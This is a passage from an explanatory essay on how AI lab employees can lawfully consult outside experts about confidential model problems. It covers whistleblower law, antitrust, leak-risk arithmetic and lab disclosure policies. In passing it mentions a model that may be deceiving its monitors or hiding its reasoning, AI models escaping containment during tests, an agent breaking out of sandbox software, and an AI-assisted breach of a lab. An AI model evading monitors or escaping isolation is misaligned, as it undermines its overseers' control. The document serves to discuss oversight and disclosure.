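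The law also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when an authority they reported to took no appropriate action in time, or when they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

In an emergency, the directive may protect a researcher who publishes evidence of a violation, but it doesn't clearly protect one who first shows the evidence to a professor in confidence. Such a conversation isn't an internal report, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. The directive does protect "facilitators", people who confidentially help someone make a report in a work-related context. A professor might qualify, but that would protect the professor from retaliation and wouldn't clearly allow the researcher to share the secret.

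The directive also requires countries to offer free, independent advice to potential whistleblowers. The advice covers procedures, legal remedies and protection from retaliation, so the researcher could learn from it where to send a report but probably not whether the model is dangerous.

The European Commission's AI Office takes reports about general-purpose models through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

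People outside Europe may be able to use the tool without getting the directive's protection. AIWI advises that protection from retaliation depends on a contract governed by EU law. Some EU countries may also be late in applying the protection to AI Act reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Who can hear a secret

The table shows whom an employee can tell and be specifically protected by each law, if the employee meets its other conditions. A dash means the law doesn't specifically protect telling that person.

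| | Lawyer | Regulator | Manager | Colleague | Contracted evaluator | Independent expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes, about a suspected violation of law | Yes, about a suspected violation of law | — | — | — | — |
| California's SB 53 | — | Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes | Covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem | — | — |
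| California's general law | — | Any government or law enforcement agency | Yes | Those with authority to investigate or correct the violation | — | — |
| New York's general law (RAISE adds no protection) | — | Any public body, usually after a supervisor | Yes | Only those with managerial authority to correct the problem | — | — |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | — | SEC staff only | — | — | — | — |
| EU directive | Left mainly to national law | Yes | Through the internal channel | If they run the internal channel | If the lab has hired it to run the internal channel | Only through a public disclosure that meets the conditions |

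A dash doesn't mean that the conversation is illegal, since an employee needs specific protection mainly when the lab hasn't given permission.

Most of these laws protect reports to managers as well as to authorities, and the federal immunity also covers disclosures to lawyers. But none of them protects an employee who shares a secret with an independent expert only to get technical advice. The EU directive comes closest, because it allows a company to appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A lab could choose one whose staff understand AI training, and an employee who reasonably suspects a violation could then report it to people who might be able to assess it.

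Lawmakers have sensible reasons to favour reports to authorities. The EU directive bars authorities from using a trade secret for anything beyond following up the report, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law. An academic owes the lab no such duty without an agreement. If employees could share secrets with anyone they considered an expert, a lab would also struggle to stop someone from sharing them with a friend at a rival company and calling the friend an expert.

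The drawback is that authorities may get worse reports. Suppose 100 employees each notice something strange in a model, and ten of them have found a real danger. If all 100 report it, the regulator has to find the ten real cases among 90 false alarms. If each employee could first consult an expert who judges nine cases in ten correctly, and reported only if the expert saw a danger, the regulator would receive nine real cases and nine false alarms. It would miss one danger but have 82 fewer reports to investigate. Without expert advice, many of the 100 would probably keep quiet, including some of the ten who had found a real danger.

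### When the employee isn't sure

Most of these laws require only a reasonable belief or suspicion, so a researcher doesn't have to rule out every innocent explanation before reporting. But someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model is deceiving its monitors may not "believe" there is a danger in the sense that SB 53 or New York's law requires. The EU's "reasonable suspicions" standard seems easier to meet, though the suspicions must still concern a violation of the law.

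The researcher can ask inside the lab first, which reveals no secrets to outsiders. Writing to a manager or someone with authority to investigate is safer than mentioning the problem to a friend on another team, because the law may protect the message if the concern proves serious. The message should describe the concern as well as the technical puzzle. "Our monitor may be missing misbehaviour, and I think our framework requires us to check" is much easier to recognise as a report than "Has anyone seen reasoning get shorter?"

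If the answer is unsatisfactory, the researcher can next ask a lawyer who doesn't work for the lab, beginning with a general description and revealing secrets only once they have a suspected violation to discuss. The lawyer may then want to consult a machine-learning expert. The federal immunity covers the researcher's disclosure to the lawyer, but it doesn't expressly allow the lawyer to pass the secret on to the expert. The lawyer could avoid this problem by asking the expert a hypothetical question that doesn't reveal the secret.

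A researcher who already has reasonable grounds to report a violation shouldn't delay just because they can't get an expert's opinion. Regulators can investigate for themselves, and the AI Office can get access to the model.

If the researcher only wants to know why the reasoning has become sparse, whistleblower law is little help. They still need to get the lab's permission or ask a question that reveals nothing confidential.

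### Peers at rival labs

A researcher at another lab does not count as an authority under any of these laws. Someone who asks a friend at a competitor for help may not intend the competitor to profit from a trade secret, but good intentions are harder to prove if the competitor starts using the secret a month later.

Even under an NDA, sharing information with a competitor can violate competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, but details of future prices, release dates or computing capacity can help competitors coordinate instead of compete. A court can also treat such exchanges as evidence of a secret agreement.

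Two researchers who compare ways to test whether a model's reasoning is honest face fairly low antitrust risk, though they could still reveal trade secrets. The antitrust risk rises if one says, "We'll drop the length penalty if you do," because that would be an agreement about how their companies build competing products. It might be lawful, since courts weigh the benefits of many joint standards against the harm to competition, but company lawyers should examine it before anyone makes a promise.

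A safety motive doesn't by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to slow AI development could face the same objection, whereas an agreement to share a test for deceptive reasoning would be easier to defend because the labs could go on competing.

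This risk became more concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Showing that several executives favoured the same policy won't be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint about parallel behaviour fails unless it includes facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Private messages between labs could supply such facts, so company lawyers have good reason to worry about informal contact even if this suit fails.

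The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law hinders safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

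Guidance from regulators could be enough for the researcher's kind of question. Regulators could state that labs may exchange methods for testing models and descriptions of safety failures, provided they leave out prices, release plans and promises about future products. Until regulators do this, a researcher who wants to ask someone at a rival lab needs approval from lawyers as well as a manager.

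## Weighing expert help against the risk of a leak

A researcher with permission to consult outsiders still has to decide how many to ask. Each extra expert raises the chance of finding the problem, but also the chance of a leak. A short calculation can compare the two effects, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured how often consulted experts find flaws in AI models or leak what they learn.

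### How many experts to ask

Suppose an unreleased model has a flaw, and finding it would avoid harm worth V. A leak would do harm worth L. Each expert independently finds the flaw with probability p and leaks the secret with probability q. The chance that all n experts miss the flaw is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The expected net gain from asking n experts is therefore:

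V(1 − (1 − p)^n) − L(1 − (1 − q)^n)

The nth expert helps only if everyone before them missed the flaw, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). They do new harm only if nobody before them leaked. So it is worth adding the nth expert as long as:

Vp(1 − p)^(n−1) > Lq(1 − q)^(n−1)

If each expert is more likely to find the flaw than to leak the secret, the expected benefit of asking another expert falls faster than the expected harm. So once an extra expert isn't worth asking, later ones won't be either.

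If solving a problem is worth 100 units (V), a leak would do 60 units of harm (L), and each expert independently has a 30% chance of solving the problem (p) and a 2% chance of leaking (q), then the first expert adds 30 units of expected benefit and 1.2 of expected harm. The tenth expert adds 1.21 units of benefit and 1.00 of harm, while the eleventh adds 0.85 of benefit and 0.98 of harm, so the best number to ask is ten. If a leak would be ten times as harmful (L = 600), the best number falls to three, because the third expert adds 14.7 units of benefit and 11.5 of harm, while the fourth adds 10.3 of benefit and 11.3 of harm.

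| Experts | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak | Net gain if L = 60 | Net gain if L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 6% | 62.2 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 10% | 77.4 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 86.2 | −12.6 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33% | 80.0 | −99.5 |

For the secret whose leak would do less harm, asking five experts gives about 90% of the gain from asking ten, so a lab loses little by stopping at five. Asking ten experts about the secret whose leak would do more harm is worse than asking nobody. A lab that is unsure of its estimates should therefore lean towards asking a small group.

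The risk of a leak should seldom rule out outside help entirely, though. On these figures, the first expert is worth asking unless a leak would do more than 15 times the harm that finding the flaw would avoid. The researcher may also doubt that there is a flaw. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, the expected value of V drops from 100 to 10, and the best number of experts for the secret that would do less harm if leaked drops to three.

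### When the assumptions fail

Experts trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things. The five SKIPJACK reviewers, for example, could easily have missed whatever the NSA had missed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the flaw is of a kind none of the experts can see, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance of finding it. One expert then has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and adding more experts can't raise that above 60%. The best number of experts to consult about the secret whose leak would do less harm falls from ten to five. Someone from another field with even a 10% chance of finding the flaws those five can't see would then add more than a sixth similar expert.

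Leaks may not be independent either. If all the experts read the material on one shared system, and it can only leak through that system, the risk is the same for ten readers as for one. But a system that holds several labs' secrets is a more attractive target for attackers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at the three companies involved one supplier. Those incidents were failures to contain AI models during tests, and no secrets are known to have leaked through the supplier, but one weak supplier can evidently cause problems for several labs at once.

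The risk of a leak is higher if the experts talk to each other. Three experts form three pairs, while ten form 45. If each pair adds a 0.5% chance that somebody overhears a careless conversation, the best number of experts to consult falls from ten to seven.

Many secrets also matter only for a limited time. If q is the chance of a leak within a year, but the lab will release the model and publish the method in three months, each expert has about a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret before then. The best number of experts rises from ten to 14 for the less damaging secret, and from three to seven for the more damaging one. A secret that rivals will probably discover anyway, as often happens with security flaws, has a lower L from the start.

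Advice also loses most of its value once the training run is over. Without a deadline, the researcher should ask one expert at a time and stop when somebody finds the flaw. This takes 3.3 experts on average. Compared with asking ten at once, it raises the net gain from 86 to 96 for the less sensitive secret and from 30 to 62 for the more sensitive one. But if each expert takes a week and the run ends in three weeks, asking one at a time reaches only three experts. The net gain for the less sensitive secret is then 63, so it is better to ask ten at once. For the more sensitive secret, asking one at a time is still better, at about 40 against 30.

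### How fast secrets get out

The value of q is the hardest to guess. The best-known attempt at something similar is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. If each of N people has a chance r of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Grimes treated this as the average number of leaks per year, which makes the chance of exposure within t years:

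1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − r)^N))

He estimated r from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. The NSA's PRISM programme for internet surveillance ran for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. With 30,000 staff, that gives roughly four chances in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives about the same rate. A scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 people over six years, gives a rate 60 times higher. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only 125 could keep it for a century with the same chance.

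For a small group, the chance of exposure is roughly N × r × t, where N is the number of people who know the secret, r is each person's chance of leaking it per year, and t is the number of years it has to last. Halving the time therefore helps as much as halving the number of people. At these rates, ten experts would have between a 0.004% and a 0.24% chance of leaking within a year. The illustrative figure of 2% per expert gives 18%, which looks far too high by comparison.

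Grimes's rates are probably much too low for this purpose. He used the largest plausible headcounts to be generous to conspirators. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the PRISM figure counts everyone at the NSA, including janitors, when the number who knew may have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 30 people knew, the same method gives a rate of 0.4% per person per year, a thousand times Grimes's estimate.

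The estimates could also be off in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that were kept. Grimes acknowledged this bias but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. Three cases can't settle whether he was right, especially when they differ so much. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, officials even published their results in medical journals.

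Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets weren't conspirators. Snowden and the others worked at the institutions and discovered what their colleagues were doing. Hagen thinks the cases still count as exposure by insiders, but the distinction matters to a lab because the academic's student or office-mate may be more likely to talk than the academic. A lab that counts only the people it told will underestimate N.

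Robbins found an error in the mathematics as well. Grimes's curves for groups whose members die off showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes accepted that his equation applied only to groups of constant size. His main results assumed such groups, so they still held, and Robbins agreed that the error made little difference to them.

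The model is a poor guide to consultation for other reasons too. It assumes that a person is equally likely to leak in every year, an assumption that *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) keeps. But academics are probably most likely to let something slip while they are working on the problem, or when the AI model comes out and everyone is discussing it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross) also argues that reasoning of this kind can't rule out small secret groups that never need new members. A consultation usually involves such a group. And unlike conspirators, academics who know a reward formula have no crime to hide or wrongdoing to expose.

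### Secrets that escape by other routes

A lab can lose its secrets even if it consults no outside experts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes a criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer. Around September 30, 2026, staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. They later found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's wallet. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials think the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

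CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that outsiders broke into OpenAI the same month, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The three researchers, from a small Indian security firm called Hacktron, said they had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). A spy would not have reported them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly hired people from US intelligence to counter espionage by foreign states (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

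None of these incidents began with a request for advice, but that doesn't show that consultation is safer than employment. Labs have far more employees than outside advisers, and a quiet leak by an adviser might never make the news.

A lab's poor security only slightly strengthens the case for consulting experts. If the secret has a 20% chance of getting out by another route, an expert's leak does new harm only in the remaining 80% of cases. For the expensive secret, that raises the best number of experts from three to four. Experts can also be hacked, so giving them the material creates new routes for thieves. The incidents are a better reason to improve security inside the lab than to be less careful with advisers.

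### The unilateralist's curse and the veto problem

The calculation so far assumes that one person chooses how many experts to ask. But several employees may know the same secret, and any of them could share it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful disclosures more likely even if everyone means well.

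Suppose sharing a training method would do more harm than good. Five employees know the method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to share. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one shares it. Whether the method gets out therefore depends on the most optimistic of the five. Similarly, winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay because the person who most overestimates an item's value is likely to buy it.

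Bostrom and colleagues give an example of private disclosure. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat spoke only to a few people he trusted, for what seemed a good reason, but he couldn't control what followed.

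People who know about the curse can correct for it by asking what they would think if they were the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the values of possible actions and people's errors in judging them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above about 1. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues against assuming that the curse afflicts every group. But most employees don't know how many colleagues are considering the same disclosure, so they can't make the correction precisely.

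Groups can also pool what they know before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking colleagues who already know the secret.

By the same arithmetic, useful consultations are more likely to be blocked when every approver has a veto. Suppose a request needs approval from a manager, a security officer, a lawyer, a research director and an executive, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting a good request. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

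The table compares four rules, assuming that five people judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time in either direction.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful disclosure goes ahead | Chance that a useful consultation doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can share | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named person | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

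In a group of five, a majority vote does best because at least three people must be wrong for the group to get the answer wrong. Letting one person decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, also removes the group's tilt towards sharing or refusing, but then that person's mistake is enough to get the answer wrong. These advantages shrink if the voters share a bias. For example, five managers who all expect to be blamed for leaks, but not for missing out on useful advice, could easily all make the same mistake.

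History gives some reason to doubt that groups should restrain individuals. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear things would have gone better overall if people had always followed their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they add that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. Such a vote is hard to imagine for a reward formula, since few people outside the lab could judge it. Ellsberg's case is also better evidence about whistleblowing than about asking for advice.

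### The argument for employee discretion

The argument for letting employees decide whom to consult has four premises:

1. The employee working on a problem knows best what to ask and who could answer.
2. Employees can usually tell which details are safe to share.
3. Having to ask permission prevents many useful consultations.
4. Managers refuse too often, because the lab bears the harm of a leak while the public gets much of the benefit of good advice.

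Employees usually know best what to ask, but that only helps them estimate V and p, and they may know little about L. The researcher whose model has stopped writing down its reasoning understands the length penalty, but may not know that another team has built its next product around the penalty, or that a rival is close to finding the same idea.

The unilateralist's curse is the main objection to the claim that employees can tell what is safe to share. If 100 people know a detail and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%. Good judgement on average isn't enough when so many people can act alone. The objection is much weaker for a result that only one researcher has seen.

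Requiring permission prevents consultations mainly when labs are slow to answer or usually refuse. Nobody has counted how many consultations labs lose this way, so the third premise is plausible for slow labs but unproven in general.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Suppose the lab would suffer only 20 of the 100 units of harm that expert help could avoid, but all of the harm from a leak. For the secret whose leak would do less harm, the lab would do best for itself by asking five experts, although asking ten would be best for everyone. For the secret whose leak would do more harm, it would ask nobody, although asking three would be best for everyone. This would happen even if its managers were honest about the numbers. But employees have biases too, such as wanting to impress friends at outside organisations. And even if managers are biased, that doesn't mean each employee should decide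 alone. The lab could instead include someone in the decision who doesn't share the managers' incentives.

### The argument for central control

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. A lab can reconsider a refusal, but it can't take back a leak.
2. Only someone who sees all the lab's disclosures can judge their combined risk.
3. A single decision-maker avoids the unilateralist's curse.
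4. Requiring approval keeps secrets in.

Refusing a researcher's request to consult an outside expert can be as irreversible as a leak. If the model then does serious damage in internal use, approving a consultation the following month won't undo it. The assumption that a lab can safely refuse now and reconsider later holds best for questions that can wait.

Individual employees can miss the combined risk of their consultations. If ten employees each consult one expert about the same secret, and each consultation carries a 2% risk of a leak, the lab faces a risk of about 18%. Reporting consultations afterwards is enough when a leak would do little harm. When a leak would do serious harm, employees need to ask first, so that someone can stop further consultations before the combined risk grows too high.

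The premise of a single decision-maker often fails in practice because the decision passes through several people who can each veto it. The lab then replaces a 41% chance of a harmful disclosure with a 41% chance of losing a useful consultation. If one person really does decide, the lab avoids both 41% risks but loses the extra accuracy of a vote.

Requiring approval can also lead employees to consult people in secret. Suppose an expert who has signed an agreement has a 2% chance of leaking, and a friend whom an employee asks privately has a 10% chance. If the lab approves 20 requests, it should expect 0.4 leaks. If it refuses all 20 and two of those employees ask a friend anyway, it should expect 0.2 leaks, but if five do, it should expect 0.5. On these numbers, refusing causes more leaks than it prevents once over a fifth of the refused employees ask a friend anyway. The lab would also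 have no record of what they shared.

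## Rules for employees and labs, tested on four cases

If employees can't get permission, or can't get it quickly, some will secretly ask a friend, so a good rule has to be easy to follow as well as strict. Labs have published some rules for raising concerns, and evaluators, former employees and whistleblower groups have proposed others. None of them quite fits a researcher who only wants an academic to look at a strange training run, but several have parts that would help.

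### What the labs have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, and for safety concerns, such as a dangerous model or a launch with weak safeguards. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussions, but anyone can take one to the Compliance team, even anonymously. Compliance then checks with specialists whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

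Under OpenAI's 13-page policy, staff can report to a government authority without telling the company first, but unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties counts as misconduct. Researchers can learn from the policy how to report a colleague for improperly consulting an academic, but it doesn't explain who can authorise a disclosure or how to ask. OpenAI may well explain this in internal documents.

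AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on an earlier version, and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. AIWI still found no way to appeal, and couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from executives. By January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their companies' policies.

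### What evaluators and former staff have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent tests of AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the December 2025 version. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can examine its inner workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

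SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows principles that expand on AEF-1. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. The pilot's ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems hard to reconcile with control over presentation, so that part of Transluce's report should be worth reading.

AEF-1 also helps show how much an expert's advice can prove. If an academic spends one afternoon reading twenty samples chosen by the lab, the review falls far short of that standard. It may be enough to suggest a cause, but the lab shouldn't call it an independent assessment. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power or access to models, were at most partly independent. They also complain that organisations with plenty of infrastructure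 drafted most of the standards, including AEF-1.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that labs should give evaluators any extra information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. They also propose a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed limits. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

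The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more cautious. It describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate", which leaves the lab to decide when to use them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, but didn't draft any.

### Where the rules conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about whom to tell first. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to start inside the company. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels because company lawyers have to act for the company. AIWI also cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally.

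OpenAI's approach makes more sense for a technical question, such as why a model's reasoning is getting shorter, because an employee doesn't need a lawyer to ask colleagues about it. An employee who suspects that managers are hiding a danger has much more to lose, so an hour with a lawyer is worth paying for.

The rules also differ on going public. The 2024 Right to Warn letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share information about risks after exhausting internal processes, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. OpenAI's policy covers public disclosure only in its appendix for EU staff, which restates the limited circumstances in which EU law may protect such disclosure. The letter's proposal needs a time limit, because a lab could otherwise prevent an employee from exhausting its internal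 process by never finishing it.

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default. METR (2026) restricts information about a nonpublic model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. These rules conflict only when the evidence for a published finding is confidential, because the Canadian guidance covers what evaluators publish about their tests, and METR's rules cover confidential information it receives while running them.

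### Six steps for an employee

Other professions already use most of what an employee would need.

1. Ask in abstract form first, as lawyers and psychologists do. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) presents this as a way for staff to get advice despite NDAs. But abstract questions can give secrets away, especially once the expert starts asking questions back. METR warns its staff that even confirming they *don't* have access to something reveals information by exclusion. To avoid this, it has standard responses to sensitive questions, and makes new staff practise them under live mock questioning.

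2. Look for an expert who already has an agreement with the lab. This comes from consultation under NDAs, and saves weeks of vetting and legal work. The expert under contract may know less about the problem than the academic does, but they can often rule out the obvious causes or suggest whom the lab should approach. The employee still has to check that the agreement covers the question.

3. Get written permission from a named person with authority over the material. Governments work this way, since only officials with written authority decide what is secret. The request should state the recipient, the material and the purpose. Some managers will happily say yes in a corridor but hesitate to put it in writing. If so, the employee has learned that the spoken yes wouldn't have protected them.

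4. Share the least that will do. Psychologists have this duty, and need to know is the government version. The difficulty is that someone who doesn't understand a problem can't be sure which facts matter. Sharing in stages mostly solves this: the expert sees a little, says what else would help, and the employee asks for permission to share that as well.

5. Keep a record of what went to whom and who approved it. METR logs its slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards, and Linux distributors have to report accidental disclosures. A record can become evidence against the person who wrote it, but without one the employee has only their memory to set against the company's email archive. It should stay on the lab's systems, with a copy to the approver, because OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it. Dismissed employees can lose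 access within minutes, so it is worth asking a lawyer what personal notes they may keep.

6. Escalate a refusal. This comes from the government's procedure for challenging secrecy and from evaluators' contracts. The risk is retaliation. AIWI cites research in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under these federal laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 95% of the cases even if everyone faced the same risk. Still, the cases are real, and an employee whose request has turned into an accusation should follow AIWI's advice and see a lawyer first.

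### What the lab owes in return

These steps achieve little if the lab ignores the request or always refuses it.

The lab should keep a list of approved experts who have already passed its checks and signed an agreement, much as a government can draw on people with clearances. Managers might fill the list with friends, so employees should be able to nominate people, and the lab should explain any rejection. Experts should also disclose their ties to labs. For example, METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses the labs' models for free. Charnock and colleagues point out that barring everyone with a connection would go too far, because so few people have the expertise.

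Requests also need a time limit for an answer, as in vulnerability disclosure. Two working days seems feasible, since OpenAI already aims to acknowledge misconduct reports that quickly. A busy manager facing a deadline may refuse because that is the safest answer for them. The lab can discourage this by counting refusals as well as delays, and by passing unanswered requests to someone more senior instead of treating them as refused.

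Every refusal should come with a written reason, as Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators. Company lawyers may dislike this because written reasons can be used in court. But a reason can be short and still include what the researcher may do: "Another team's product depends on the reward formula, but you may share the samples."

An employee who disagrees should be able to appeal to someone outside their reporting line. US officials can take a disputed classification to a panel from several agencies, and Transluce can take a dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such a panel may not know what a secret is worth to the company, but managers can explain that, and a named executive can still overrule the panel in writing. Speed is a bigger problem, and at least one member would have to be on call to decide urgent cases within hours.

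The lab should also promise not to refuse a request merely to avoid embarrassment. The US government has this rule for classification, and Charnock and colleagues want it for redactions. When a document contains both a trade secret and bad news, one test is whether the lab would have shared it if the news had been good. If the lab published a graph last year that showed good results, it can hardly claim that this year's version must stay secret because of what it measures.

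Balesni's account suggests that labs also need to promise not to punish an employee who follows the procedure honestly, even if the lab later decides that the approval was a mistake. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, and a safe harbour would protect evaluators, but neither clearly protects an employee who has asked for technical advice. To prevent abuse, the promise should cover only the disclosure described in the written request.

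### Four cases

The three established practices often give different advice about the same problem.

| Case | NDA | Coordinated disclosure | Cleared review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexplained training effect | Sign an agreement with the academic, then share what it covers | Tell only people who can help, and set a date for telling others | Decide what the academic needs, vet them, and ask a second team inside the lab |
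| A flaw in software that other companies use | Say nothing until each company signs | Tell the software's makers now, other affected companies through a coordinator, and the public after a fix | Tell vetted staff who need to act; skip vetting only if lives are in imminent danger |
| An evaluator's question outside the agreed scope | Decline until both sides amend the contract | Answer if the evaluator can help fix a problem | Decline until someone with authority decides that the evaluator needs to know |
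| A refusal three days before a release | Accept it, or get approval for someone already under an agreement | Give the lab a short deadline, then warn the people at risk | Challenge the refusal, and ask the head of the lab for an emergency exception |

#### The training effect

The researcher's model is still leaving steps out of its reasoning, and the run has three weeks left. On Monday the researcher asks the academic the abstract question and gets a list of possible causes, with a test for each. By Thursday the tests show that the length penalty explains about half of the effect, but nobody under contract can explain the rest.

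The researcher now asks the research director for permission to show the academic the penalty and twenty samples on public maths problems. The director agrees but withholds the reward formula, because another team's product depends on it. The academic, who is on the approved list, notices that the reasoning is sparsest on problems that resemble exam questions and asks to see the lab's internal tests. The permission doesn't cover those, so the researcher makes a second request, for ten test questions only. Meanwhile, a team that wasn't involved in the run looks at the same samples. The researcher stops consulting people once somebody finds the cause.

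Here the practices are mostly similar in whom the lab should ask, but they differ in what happens afterwards. An NDA could keep the academic quiet for years, while coordinated disclosure would let other labs learn about the effect and check their own models. The lab can satisfy both aims by setting one date for confidentiality about the effect to end and another for the method.

#### The shared flaw

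An engineer at an AI lab discovers that an agent can break out of the software the lab uses to isolate agents. Volunteers maintain this software, and at least three other labs use it. The engineer's lab can fix its own copy in an afternoon.

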